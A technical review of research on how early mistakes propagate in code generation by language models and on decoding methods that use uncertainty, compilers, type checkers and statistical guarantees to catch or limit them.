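| What the model receives | CodeGen 350M | CodeGen 2B | InCoder 1B | InCoder 6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct prefix | 43.0% | 54.9% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
| Prefix with one changed operator | 0.7% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
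| Problem description only | 4.7% | 9.3% | 3.9% | 6.9% |
| Changed prefix, suspicious line rewritten first | 14.1% | 24.9% | 9.1% | 16.4% |
| Changed prefix, finished program repaired | 22.5% | 23.6% | 22.7% | 25.2% |

All four models did worse with the altered prefix than with no partial code. Mistakes from real programming contest submissions had a similar effect, lowering the larger CodeGen model's pass rate from 37.8% to 4.3%.

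Since only the operator differed, the difficulty of the task can't explain the drop. But the experiment overstates the damage from a typical wrong token. Dinh and colleagues chose changes that broke a working program, so the data leaves out harmless slips. They also inserted the mistakes themselves, and a model might respond differently to mistakes it is likely to make.

To find the line suspected of containing the mistake, the researchers compared the probability of each token in the prefix with that of the model's most likely token at the same step. Rewriting the line with the largest gap raised the larger CodeGen model's pass rate from 3.1% to 24.9%. The token probabilities therefore contained some evidence of the planted mistake, but the model made little use of it when continuing the code without this rewrite.

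Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, disturbed the model's computation instead of its text. They simulated hardware faults, which can flip a single bit in memory or during a calculation, in three open models with about 4 to 9 billion parameters. They used greedy decoding so that any change in the output came from the fault.

| Timing of the fault (HumanEval, average of three models) | Fault in a calculation | Fault in a stored weight |
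|---|---|---|
| No fault | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| While generating the first token | 38.5% | 37.4% |
| At a random later token | 42.0% | 41.9% |

Some of the later faults may have occurred after the program was complete, which would make them harmless. Huang and colleagues therefore also injected faults into Phi-3.5-mini at fixed steps between the second and the 64th token. The model was again less likely to recover from early faults than from late ones. Calculation faults test the effect of timing more fairly than memory faults, because a calculation fault directly affects only one step, while a damaged weight stays damaged and so does more harm the earlier it occurs.

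The average losses are small partly because many faults don't change the chosen token. On one mathematics problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth step. Faults at most of these steps left accuracy near 100%, but faults at two of them lowered it by up to 10 percentage points. This fits the idea that most of the risk comes from a few decisions, though the detailed test was not on code.

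### Whether models notice their own mistakes

The models in the planted-bug experiment date from 2022, and newer models might notice a mistake and correct it. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, it has to look up one word's number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per step, its chance of having made no mistakes would have fallen below half only after about 69 steps.

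The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each new step against the previous total, so a step counted as correct if the model added the right number, even to a wrong total. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. The independent-error model underestimates errors here because one mistake makes the next more likely.

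Larger models were just as susceptible to errors in the earlier answers, but models that reason before answering were not affected. In a separate test of how many steps a model could carry out in one turn, GPT-5 with reasoning completed more than 2,100, while DeepSeek-V3 without reasoning failed at four.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct a mistake because they don't know better. The benchmark places the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, mostly in mathematics problems. The blind spot is the share of the model's corrections that disappears when the error is its own:

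$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

For example, a model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, had a blind spot of 41.4%. Reasoning models had small or even negative blind spots, where negative means that a model corrected its own errors more often than the user's.

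Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own text.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% |

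These models could correct the mistake but usually did not. Tsui attributes this to training data. Most examples in ordinary instruction datasets contain no phrases such as "wait" or "hold on", whereas examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on about 5,300 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The blind spot is much harder to measure for mistakes that models make naturally. When Tsui showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4% to 11%. For the others, a model may not have known the right answer, so prompting it to look again would not necessarily help.

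Neither Sinha and colleagues nor Tsui tested code, where correcting a mistake can be harder. A reasoning model can revise its approach before it writes the program. A completion tool that returns only code can write "Wait" only in a comment. Unless the tool can edit earlier output, it can't delete the wrong bracket in `moving_averages`, so the model has to write a later line that makes the faulty loop work.

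## Pausing, branching or stopping when the model is unsure

A decoding method can limit the damage from an early mistake by catching a doubtful token before it enters the prefix. Estimating how good the finished code would be for every candidate token would be too slow, so several methods use the model's uncertainty to decide where to run a faster check.

In all these methods, the tool measures the model's uncertainty at each step or at the start of each line and compares it with a threshold. If the uncertainty is below the threshold, the model writes the next token as usual. Otherwise, the tool may look a few tokens ahead, follow several branches, have the model reason in words, or stop and show what it has so far.

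A lower threshold catches more wrong tokens but requires more computation, and many of the extra checks fall on harmless choices. Accuracy can also drop, because a check sometimes replaces a good token with a bad one.

### AdaDec step by step

AdaDec, the method by He and colleagues, looks ahead when entropy is high:

1. Before first use, the researchers feed reference solutions from BigCodeBench to the model. They record the entropy at each step and whether the model's most probable token matched the reference. A logistic regression on these records gives an entropy threshold for that model. The thresholds for nine models ranged from 0.62 to 1.32.
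2. During generation, AdaDec computes the entropy at every step. If it is at or below the threshold, the model takes the most probable token.
3. If entropy is above the threshold, AdaDec takes the three most probable tokens and extends each by up to five more, using greedy decoding.
4. It averages the log-probabilities along each path, keeps the first token of the best path and returns to step 2.

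Suppose one candidate has a probability of 0.40 and leads to five tokens at 0.80 each, while another has 0.30 and leads to five at 0.95. The average log-probabilities are −0.34 and −0.24, so AdaDec chooses the second candidate, which greedy decoding would have rejected.

In one HumanEval+ problem, a function has to check whether a dictionary's keys are all lower-case strings or all upper-case strings. Greedy decoding produced code that crashed when a key was a number. AdaDec's program diverged from the greedy one at a point where entropy was 2.20. AdaDec chose `if` there, which led to code that first checked whether every key was a string.

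AdaDec can miss a near-tie between two tokens. An even split between `>` and `>=` has an entropy of 0.69, below the threshold for eight of the nine models. The lookahead also favours predictable code, even when that code builds on a wrong token.

He and colleagues compared AdaDec with beam search, which keeps the three most probable partial programs at every step, and with AdapT, which samples at a higher temperature at the start of each line. They tested nine models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. DevEval consists of functions from real repositories. The table shows averages over the models, with changes from greedy decoding in percentage points.

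| Benchmark | AdapT | Beam search | AdaDec | Greedy time per problem | Time added by beam search | Time added by AdaDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | +1.4 | +3.1 | +3.6 | 6.4 s | 7.4 s | 0.8 s |
| MBPP+ | +0.6 | +4.0 | +7.6 | 2.9 s | 2.1 s | 0.3 s |
| DevEval | −0.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 | 20.4 s | 24.6 s | 7.5 s |

AdaDec's clearest advantage over beam search is speed. It also solved more problems in 19 of the 27 model-benchmark pairs, but on HumanEval+ each method solved more with four models and they tied with one.

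AdaDec's large average gain on MBPP+ comes mostly from four general-purpose Qwen3 models, which gained 13.7 points on average with their reasoning mode switched off. The five coding models gained 2.7 points with AdaDec and 1.9 with beam search. Qwen3-8B solved only 29% of the problems with greedy decoding, fewer than the smaller Qwen3-4B. He and colleagues mention that greedy decoding sometimes fell into repetitive loops that AdaDec avoided, so some of the gain may come from avoiding these loops rather than correcting logic.

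### What a lower threshold buys

For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B on HumanEval+, He and colleagues also varied the threshold. Each pause adds at most 15 lookahead tokens (three candidates of five tokens each), which gives the upper limits in the third column.

| Entropy threshold | Steps with a pause | Most lookahead tokens per 100 steps | Problems solved, of 164 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 0% | 0 | 102 |
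| 1.485 | 0.8% | 12 | 103 |
| 1.085 | 2.2% | 32 | 106 |
| 0.985 (learned) | 2.8% | 42 | 107 |
| 0.885 | 3.5% | 52 | 107 |
| 0.485 | 7.8% | 117 | 104 |

The lowest threshold nearly tripled the lookahead, but the model solved three fewer problems with it than with the learned threshold. Differences this small don't show exactly which threshold is best, but they suggest that checking more often stops helping fairly soon.

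The right threshold also depends on the model. Using a fixed threshold of 1.2 for all nine models raised HumanEval+ scores by an average of 1.8 points, half the gain from learned thresholds. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, the best threshold hardly changed on data science tasks, but He and colleagues recommend learning a new one after fine-tuning.

### Following several branches

AdaDec drops the losing candidates after a few tokens, but other methods keep them for longer. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, 2026) lets the number of branches at each step grow with entropy, up to five. On HumanEval with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the method solved 31.3% of the problems, compared with 28.8% for beam search and 27.0% for greedy decoding. It explored 965 branches on average, fewer than the 1,200 explored by beam search.

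Drawing five samples and keeping the best-scoring one also solved 27.0%, so branching did better than extra samples at a similar budget. But the 95% intervals extend about seven percentage points either way, and the difference is only about seven problems. The researchers prove that their method finds more probable text than a fixed number of branches would for the same computation, but more probable code is not necessarily correct.

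*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of answers. It branches only where entropy is high and the most probable token also gives a high attention weight to some earlier token. The attention condition is meant to skip uncertainty that is only about phrasing. At each branching point, the method follows several of the most probable tokens. Once the tree has 20 branches, each one continues to its end by ordinary sampling.

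The researchers compared these 20 answers with 20 independent samples, using three Qwen2.5 models on seven sets of mathematics and science problems. A problem counted as solved if any of the 20 answers was right. Entropy-Tree solved more problems in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and problem set, the same number in four and fewer in two. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 83.4% of problems with Entropy-Tree and 80.6% with independent samples. Branching at random points did worse than Entropy-Tree, so entropy helped in choosing where to branch.

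Wei and colleagues did not test code. A programmer would also need a way to pick the right program out of the 20, which this measure of success leaves out.

### Reasoning before an uncertain line

A model can also work through a difficult line in words before writing it. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Chain-of-Thought for Code Generation with LLMs*, measure uncertainty at each line's first token after the indentation, using either entropy or the gap between the two highest probabilities. If uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the model samples several short pieces of reasoning, each followed by a version of the line. The method keeps the version with the largest average gap between each token's probability and that of its closest rival.

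With DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, the better of the two measures raised the pass rate on HumanEval from 48.1% to 56.1%. On MHPP, a set of 210 harder Python problems, it raised the pass rate from 24.7% to 26.2%, or about three more problems solved. The reported 6.1% improvement on MHPP is relative. A Qwen model gained less than one percentage point on each benchmark.

The model did worse than with no reasoning when the threshold was below 0.1, which made it reason before many more lines. Zhu and colleagues call this overthinking. In one example, the model would have written a correct solution directly, but its reasoning led it to a faulty shortcut. The method also checks only the first token of each line, so it would never pause at the operator in `return age >= 18`.

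Training can replace a fixed rule for when to pause. In *Think Anywhere in Code Generation*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to insert reasoning at any point in its code, first with about 5,000 examples and then with reinforcement learning. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 61.0% to 70.3%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to reason only at the start scored 68.4%, so being able to pause mid-code added about two points. Instructing the original model to pause lowered its score to 56.9%.

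The trained model tended to pause where entropy would otherwise have been high, although nobody had given it an entropy threshold.

### Can a weak signal guide self-correction?

AdaDec and similar methods act on single tokens or lines. A simpler approach is to score the finished program and generate another if the score is poor. Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on three small models in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*. They first measured how five estimates correlated with passing the tests on HumanEval. An uncertainty estimate should correlate negatively with passing, while an estimated pass rate should correlate positively.

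| Estimate | How the researchers obtain it | Llama 3B | Qwen 3B | DeepSeek 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | Average over the program | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Stated confidence | The model gives a number | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| P(True) | Share of sampled programs that pass the tests | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Entropy ensemble | Mean and variance of entropy over reworded prompts | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
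| Semantic entropy probe | Predicts from activations whether samples would behave differently | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.42 |

P(True) looks best, but it uses the benchmark's own tests, and a developer who had those tests could run the program on them instead. None of the estimates that need no tests worked well on all three models.

Rakasi and colleagues chose the probe for the next stage because it is cheap, and used it in three policies:

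- **Adaptive decoding** reads the probe before the model writes any code. If uncertainty is high, the model uses a decoding method with entropy thresholds modelled on AdaDec's.
- **Uncertainty-based correction** reads the probe after the program is finished. If uncertainty is high, the model samples new programs until one scores below the threshold, with at most five attempts.
- **Verification-based correction** samples new programs until one passes all the tests, again with at most five attempts.

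The table gives the number of problems solved, out of 31 for HumanEval and 155 for BigCodeBench.

| Benchmark and model | Greedy | Adaptive decoding | Uncertainty-based | Verification-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Llama | 12 | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| HumanEval, Qwen | 25 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| HumanEval, DeepSeek | 19 | 17 | 18 | 27 |
| BigCodeBench, Llama | 42 | 39 | 37 | 57 |
| BigCodeBench, Qwen | 46 | 39 | 40 | 58 |
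| BigCodeBench, DeepSeek | 28 | 29 | 37 | 59 |

Adaptive decoding lowered the score in four of the six rows, and uncertainty-based correction lowered it in five. Many of these losses are only one to three problems, which weakens the evidence of harm. Over the three BigCodeBench rows together, uncertainty-based correction solved 114 problems and greedy decoding solved 116. Correction also took 2.5 to 3.6 times as long, which is hard to justify when it didn't solve more problems.

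The loss for DeepSeek on HumanEval conflicts with the gain of five problems that He and colleagues report for a model of the same size and family. Rakasi and colleagues attribute the loss to thresholds that did not transfer between datasets, whereas He and colleagues found theirs fairly stable. The loss and the gain are both small, and the two procedures are not identical.

Replacing flagged programs with new samples can lower accuracy even when the uncertainty signal flags wrong programs more often than correct ones. Suppose greedy decoding solves 80 of 100 problems, and the signal flags 30% of the correct programs and 60% of the wrong ones. The policy would then replace 24 correct programs and 12 wrong ones. If a new sample fails on 15% of the problems the model had solved and succeeds on 15% of those it had not, the policy would break 3.6 programs and repair 1.8. For a model that solves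 only 40 problems, the same signal would lead it to break 1.8 and repair 5.4.

This fits the one case where uncertainty-based correction helped, DeepSeek on BigCodeBench, since DeepSeek had the lowest starting score on that benchmark. It doesn't explain why Llama and Qwen, which started only slightly higher, scored worse after correction.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) reports similar damage from revising code unconditionally. In one setup with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, three successive rounds of revision broke 6, 7 and 22 more programs than they fixed. When revision stopped as soon as a program passed its tests, the same process fixed more programs than it broke.

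### The same budget spent on more samples

Verification-based correction amounts to drawing more samples and keeping one that passes the tests. It can hardly lower the score, because the same tests determine both when sampling stops and how the result is scored. Its gains therefore show the value of good tests and are weak evidence about uncertainty.

Resampling with tests also provides a baseline for the other methods. For DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, it took 2.4 times as long as greedy decoding on HumanEval and raised the number of problems solved from 19 to 27 of 31. AdaDec took about 1.6 times as long as greedy decoding on HumanEval+ and raised the number from 102 to 107 of 164. A developer who already has thorough tests would do better to spend the extra time on resampling.

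Without tests, extra samples are much less useful because the tool still has to choose among them. AdaDec then has an advantage because it takes little extra time. On HumanEval+, it added 12% to the time on average, far less than generating even one more program would.

### Stopping a completion early

A completion tool can also stop and let the developer supply what the model can't predict. In 2024, Sun and colleagues built a controller for this, a probe that runs after some or all of the model's layers and selects one of three actions. "Continue" runs the next layer. "Exit" skips the remaining layers and writes the token that the current layer predicts. "Stop" ends the completion and shows the tokens written so far.

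The training data labels a layer "stop" if neither it nor any later layer predicts the right next token. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, 81% of the stop decisions were right, so about one in five cut off a completion whose next token the model could have predicted. The controller also missed many wrong tokens. With cautious settings, it made generation 11.2% faster on average, while overlap with the original code fell by 1.1%.

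Two annotators then judged whether they would accept the Java completions. At the most aggressive of three settings, acceptance rose from 39.8% to 46.2% for CodeGen and fell from 46.7% to 44.9% for GPT-2. With 383 completions per group, chance could produce differences of about seven points. Some completions became acceptable because the controller had removed a faulty ending, but developers also received less code, with CodeGen's average completion shrinking from 8.6 tokens to 6.4.

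GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the 2022 CodeGen model had only 350 million parameters. Both wrote at most ten tokens at a time, so the exact rates are of historical interest.

### Abandoning a whole attempt

Recent work on stopping concerns coding agents, which may spend tens of thousands of tokens reading files, editing and running tests. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 agent runs. They used the agent's first actions, rather than its token probabilities, to predict whether a run would succeed.

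After 20,000 tokens, even a fine-tuned language model did no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. The early record helped somewhat to tell easy tasks from hard ones, but restarting means trying the same task again. A signal is useful for deciding whether to restart only if it shows that the current attempt is worse than the next one is likely to be.

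The researchers also simulated restarts under a fixed token budget. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, restarting the runs with the lowest scores solved up to two percentage points more tasks than restarting runs at random. Nearly all of that gain came from not restarting runs on easy tasks. In 216 of 224 settings, letting every run continue solved more tasks with fewer tokens than either restart policy.

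Stopping a run that would have failed saves computation even without a restart. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, trained a small monitor on the outcomes of finished runs and report that it predicts failure well enough to produce a net saving, though it may also stop some runs that would have succeeded.

Restarting works better if the agent keeps its partial work. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), a monitor stopped runs that seemed likely to fail. Restarting from scratch raised the share of tasks Qwen3.6-27B solved only from 66.6% to 66.8%. With the same monitor and alarms, passing the abandoned run's edits to the new run raised it to 71.8%.

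## What can be checked before a program is finished

High uncertainty only suggests that a prefix contains an error, but a parser or type checker can sometimes prove it, because some prefixes have no valid continuation. Proving that a prefix will lead to a correct program is much harder.

### Three claims about a prefix

A tool that approves an unfinished program could be making any of these claims:

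- The prefix can still become a valid program, one that the language's parser or compiler accepts.
- It can still become a correct program, one that does what the developer asked.
- This model will probably finish it correctly, which means that its completion value is high.

Suppose the model has written this much:

```python
def is_adult(age):
    """Return True if age, in whole years, is 18 or more."""
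    return age >
```

Any number would make the program valid, and `17` would make it correct. But in the earlier example, the model writes `18` here with a probability of 0.60 and `17` with 0.35, so it will usually finish with the bug.

A program can still turn out correct after `return age > 18`, because the line could continue with `or age == 18`. Python also lets a second definition of `is_adult` replace the first. Almost any valid prefix can therefore be extended into a correct program, so a developer learns very little about the code already there from knowing that a correct completion exists.

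A prefix that can't become valid can't become correct either, whichever model continues it. This makes validity checks good at rejecting prefixes, but a prefix that passes may still have a completion value near zero.

A prefix $s$ can become valid in a language $L$ if there is some text $w$ such that $s$ followed by $w$ is in $L$. *ChopChop* (2025) extends this to other properties by checking whether any program that starts with the prefix satisfies a given constraint. In *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026) call a checker complete if it never rejects a prefix that could become valid, and sound if it never accepts one that couldn't.

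### Rejecting tokens that lead nowhere

In constrained decoding, a checker blocks any next token that would make it impossible to complete a valid program. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes how to build such a checker from a parser that stops at the first impossible symbol. For example, the checker would block a closing bracket after `return age >`. Building the checker is harder because a model's token may cover several of the language's symbols or only part of one.

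A grammar check catches few of the errors models make in typed languages. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He et al., 2025) found that only 6% of compile errors in generated TypeScript were syntax errors. The other 94% broke the type rules, which determine what operations a program may apply to each kind of value, such as a number or a string.

In one of their examples, `num` is a number and the model has just written `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires a string.

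| Next text | Grammar check | Type check | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `;` | reject | reject | The bracket is still open |
| `ber` | accept | reject | No variable has the name `number` |
| `()` | accept | reject | A number is not a function |
| `, 10)` | accept | reject | `parseInt` would receive a number |
| `.toString()` | accept | accept | This turns the number into a string |

Without constraints, CodeLlama 34B wrote `, 10)`, which doesn't compile. With type checking, it wrote `.toString()`. The algorithm works as follows:

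1. The model computes its next-token probabilities, and the tool samples one token.
2. The checker tests whether the prefix plus this token can still become a well-typed program.
3. If it can, the tool keeps the token. Otherwise, it sets the token's probability to zero, rescales the others and samples again.
4. The model may end the program only when the program is already valid.

In step 2, the checker tracks the unfinished expression and the type of every variable. It then searches for operations that lead from the current type to the required one, such as `.toString()`, which turns a number into a string. The search skips some complicated types to ensure that it ends, so the checker can reject valid code.

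With Gemma 2 2B, the first sampled token passed the check 99.4% of the time. Constrained decoding increased the median time per problem by about 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. Checking the whole vocabulary at every step, as earlier systems did, took more than five minutes on every problem.

### Fewer compile errors, few extra passes

Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP. When the models wrote functions from descriptions, type constraints reduced compile errors by an average of 75% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by only about two percentage points, a relative gain of 3.5%. The relative gain was 5.0% for translation from Python and 37.0% for repairing programs that didn't compile.

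Only about 8% of the unconstrained HumanEval programs failed to compile, so removing every compile error would have limited the gain from writing functions to at most about eight points. A program that compiles can still have the wrong logic, and some compile errors remained because the model got stuck in a loop after a token was rejected and never finished the program.

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same checker on the same six models and found a loss instead of a gain. The test used three temperatures, with ten runs per setting. Unconstrained decoding passed more tests in all 24 settings, by a statistically significant margin in 22. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval at temperature 0.1, the pass rate was 82.3% without constraints and 72.3% with them.

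The experiments applied the checker differently. Mündler and colleagues used constrained decoding only when a program failed to compile without it, because their checker didn't support some TypeScript features. Biagiola and colleagues compared fully constrained with unconstrained decoding, so the checker could also break programs that would have worked. It would have rejected 982 (23%) of the 4,231 unconstrained programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled.

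One reason for these rejections is that the checker doesn't allow a program to call a function defined further down. In a task about counting palindromes, the model started to write a call to `isPalindrome`, which it would normally define later. The checker blocked that name after `is`, and the model wrote the built-in `isNaN` instead. It then added a helper function that it never called. The prefix ending in `is` could still have become a correct program, but the checker had blocked the continuation the model would probably have written.

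Constraints worked better when the checker accepted every valid program. Biagiola and colleagues tested this on TOML, a configuration file format. Checking against the complete grammar improved results by 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54% for a 2-billion-parameter one. Removing some features from the grammar lowered performance by as much as 97%.

### How masking changes the remaining probabilities

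Blocking a token, or masking it, raises the probabilities of the other tokens so that they add up to one again. This isn't the same as drawing from the model's valid programs in their original proportions. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that exact sampling would also weight each token by the chance that the model goes on to finish validly. If $p(t)$ is the original probability of token $t$ and $C(t)$ is that chance, then

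$$\text{masked: } \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{\text{allowed } u} p(u)} \qquad\qquad \text{exact: } \frac{p(t)\,C(t)}{\sum_u p(u)\,C(u)}$$

Suppose a model writes five binary digits, with 0 and 1 equally likely each time, and the grammar allows only `00000` and the 16 strings that start with 1. The 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/17. But both digits are allowed at the first step, so masking leaves them at 1/2 each. After a 0, every remaining digit must be 0, so masking gives `00000` a probability of 1/2. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses this distortion as its example.

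Masking can also make a confidence score misleading. If the checker blocks everything except one token, that token's probability becomes 1 after rescaling, even if the model originally gave it 0.001. A tool that scores constrained code should therefore use the probabilities from before masking.

The model's original probabilities can show where a checker has steered it toward programs it was unlikely to generate. Biagiola and colleagues found that, at temperature 0.1, constrained programs were significantly less probable under the model than unconstrained ones on about 22% of tasks. For Gemma 2 2B on HumanEval, programs that ran out of time were the least probable. On problems where constrained and unconstrained generation both produced a correct program, the probabilities were nearly identical.

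### Compiling an unfinished program

A token filter can block an error but can't change the earlier line that caused it. Here is a simplified version of an example from Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, in the programming language Rust:

```rust
fn label(text: &mut String) -> String {
    let head = &text[..8];
    text.drain(..8);
    let urgent = head.
```

The variable `head` refers to the first eight bytes of `text`, which the next line deletes. Rust forbids using `head` after that. Without the final dot, the prefix could still become valid, because `head` might be the start of a longer name, such as a function defined later. A filter would therefore block the dot, and the model would have to generate such a name. The natural repair is to copy the eight bytes in the second line, but a filter can't change code that has already been generated.

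Generative compilation turns an unfinished program into a complete one so that the ordinary Rust compiler can check it. It keeps the code already written, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and adds the missing brackets. If the compiler finds an error, the tool gives the model the error message and the unfinished code, and the model can revise any line. The tool ignores errors that later code could resolve, such as a call to a function that hasn't been written yet.

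For a small language modelled on Rust, the researchers proved that this method never rejects a prefix that could become valid and, at the end of a statement, never accepts one that couldn't. They checked both proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. For full Rust, they give informal arguments for each language feature.

Seven models were tested on translating C projects into Rust and on using recently changed libraries. In most combinations of model and task, feedback during generation led to fewer compile errors and more correct code than feedback given after the whole file was written. The method needs no access to token probabilities, so it also works with closed commercial models.

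### Going back after an error

ROCODE combines a compiler with the model's entropy. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *ROCODE*, describe a loop that runs after each statement:

1. **Check.** A compiler examines the code so far. If test inputs are available, the tool also runs the code. A separate check looks for repetitive output, such as an endless series of `elif` branches.
2. **Go back.** The tool first returns to the reported location of the error. If the same error recurs or the report has no line number, it returns to the start of the statement with the highest-entropy token.
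3. **Discourage the failed path.** The tool multiplies the probability of each token on that path by $0.9^d$, where $d$ is its distance in tokens from the return point. It then rescales the probabilities, and the model continues.

The penalty is mild because some tokens on the failed path may be correct. Suppose the wrong token had a probability of 0.95 and came ten tokens after the return point. The penalty multiplies this probability by 0.35, and after rescaling it is still 0.87. If each failure applied the same penalty, it would take three failures in total to bring the probability below one half.

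The table shows results for CodeLlama 7B, a model from 2023, with greedy decoding. PG-TD is a search method that uses test results.

| Method | HumanEval passed | HumanEval compiled | MBPP passed | MBPP compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 31.1% | 80.5% | 35.5% | 82.0% |
| Revision after finishing | 31.3% | 79.9% | 35.7% | 82.1% |
| PG-TD | 46.3% | 82.3% | not tested | not tested |
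| ROCODE | 53.8% | 95.8% | 40.5% | 98.7% |

ROCODE reached 57.3% on HumanEval with sampling instead of greedy decoding. It used 19% fewer tokens than revising finished programs but took about twice as long as ordinary generation.

The gain was probably much larger on HumanEval than on MBPP because HumanEval's problem descriptions include examples with expected outputs to test against, while on MBPP the researchers used one test input without its answer. The share of MBPP programs that compiled rose by 17 percentage points, but the share that passed rose by only five.

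The compiler also detected errors better than entropy did. When Jiang and colleagues used high entropy instead of the compiler to decide when to go back, the HumanEval pass rate fell from 57.3% to 45.1%. It fell to 50.7% when they removed the penalty, and to 50.6% when they restarted from the beginning after every error.

Without running the code, ROCODE can find syntax errors, type mismatches and undeclared names, depending on the language. Division by zero, an index beyond the end of a list and an endless loop appear only when the code runs with an input that triggers them. The wrong loop bound in `moving_averages` causes neither a compile error nor a crash. Only a test that compares the output with the expected averages would reveal it, and the function must be complete enough to return a result before that test can be used.

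### Scoring a prefix by how it might end

PG-TD (2023) searches for prefixes that lead to correct programs using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores several continuations and spends more effort on promising ones. Each time it completes a program, it runs the tests and uses the result as a reward for the choices that led there. These rewards give a rough estimate of completion value that improves with every attempt.

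In the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, PG-TD took about four times as long as ordinary sampling. It also needs tests with expected outputs, and its score for a prefix can be no better than those tests.

A learned score can avoid repeating this search for every request. *The Parser Already Knows* introduces SHIM, which learns to correct the distortion that masking causes. It uses the parser's internal state, which contains information about which continuations will remain valid after each candidate token. This brings the probabilities closer to those of exact sampling. However, SHIM scores only whether a prefix will become valid, so it wouldn't score `> 17` above `> 18`.

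### A guarantee for programs with holes

Statistical guarantees instead allow some errors but limit how often they occur. In *PAC Prediction Sets for Large Language Models of Code* (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct"), Khakhar, Mell and Bastani (2023) replace uncertain parts of a program with holes. The resulting partial program represents every program that a developer could make by filling in the holes.

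The method starts from a finished program and its syntax tree. An optimisation algorithm removes whole branches of the tree so that the remaining code has a high enough probability under the model. The researchers choose that probability threshold using a calibration set of tasks with reference programs. If $Z$ is the calibration set, the guarantee is

$$P_Z\bigl[\,P(\text{the reference program fits the partial program}) \ge 1 - \epsilon\,\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

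With $\epsilon = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.01$, there is at least a 99% chance that the calibration set yields a method whose partial programs fit the reference on at least 85% of new tasks. With 100 calibration tasks, the threshold may miss the reference on at most six, well below 15, because a method could do well on a small sample by luck.

The guarantee requires the calibration tasks and the new tasks to be independent draws from the same distribution. It applies to new tasks on average, so it doesn't give an 85% chance for each particular program. Fitting the reference is a form of exact match, so it doesn't test whether the code works.

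At these settings, the method removed about 45% of the syntax tree for SQL queries and about 55% for Python programs written by Codex. The models' complete first answers already matched the reference about 70% of the time for SQL and 74% for Python, so raising the match rate to 85% required removing roughly half of the code. One hole was usually enough, which suggests that the errors were often close together.

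### A guarantee for programs shown or withheld

In *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, Jeong, Kim and Park (2025) describe a tool that shows a whole program if its average log-probability per token exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns "I don't know". To label the calibration programs, they generate hundreds of test inputs per problem and compare each program's outputs with those of a reference solution.

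The guarantee limits the false discovery rate, the share of shown programs that are wrong:

$$P_Z\bigl[\,P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{shown}) \le U\,\bigr] \ge 1 - \delta$$

The method computes the bound $U$ from the calibration set and searches for a threshold that keeps $U$ at or below a chosen target. If no threshold does, it returns the lowest bound it can find. The main experiments used $\delta = 0.1$, so the bound holds for at least 90% of calibration sets. As with the holes, the calibration tasks and new tasks must come from the same distribution.

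A program counted as correct if it would pass at least 65% of the generated tests. This is a weak standard, since a function meant to check whether someone is at least 18 could use `return age > 18` and be wrong only for age 18. The table shows results for GPT-4o.

| Problems | Target for wrong programs | Wrong if all are shown | Wrong among those shown | Programs withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
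| APPS | 30% | 43.1% | 22.4% | 66.3% |
| MBPP | 40% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 0.4% |
| HumanEval | 30% | 20.7% | 4.9% | 83.6% |
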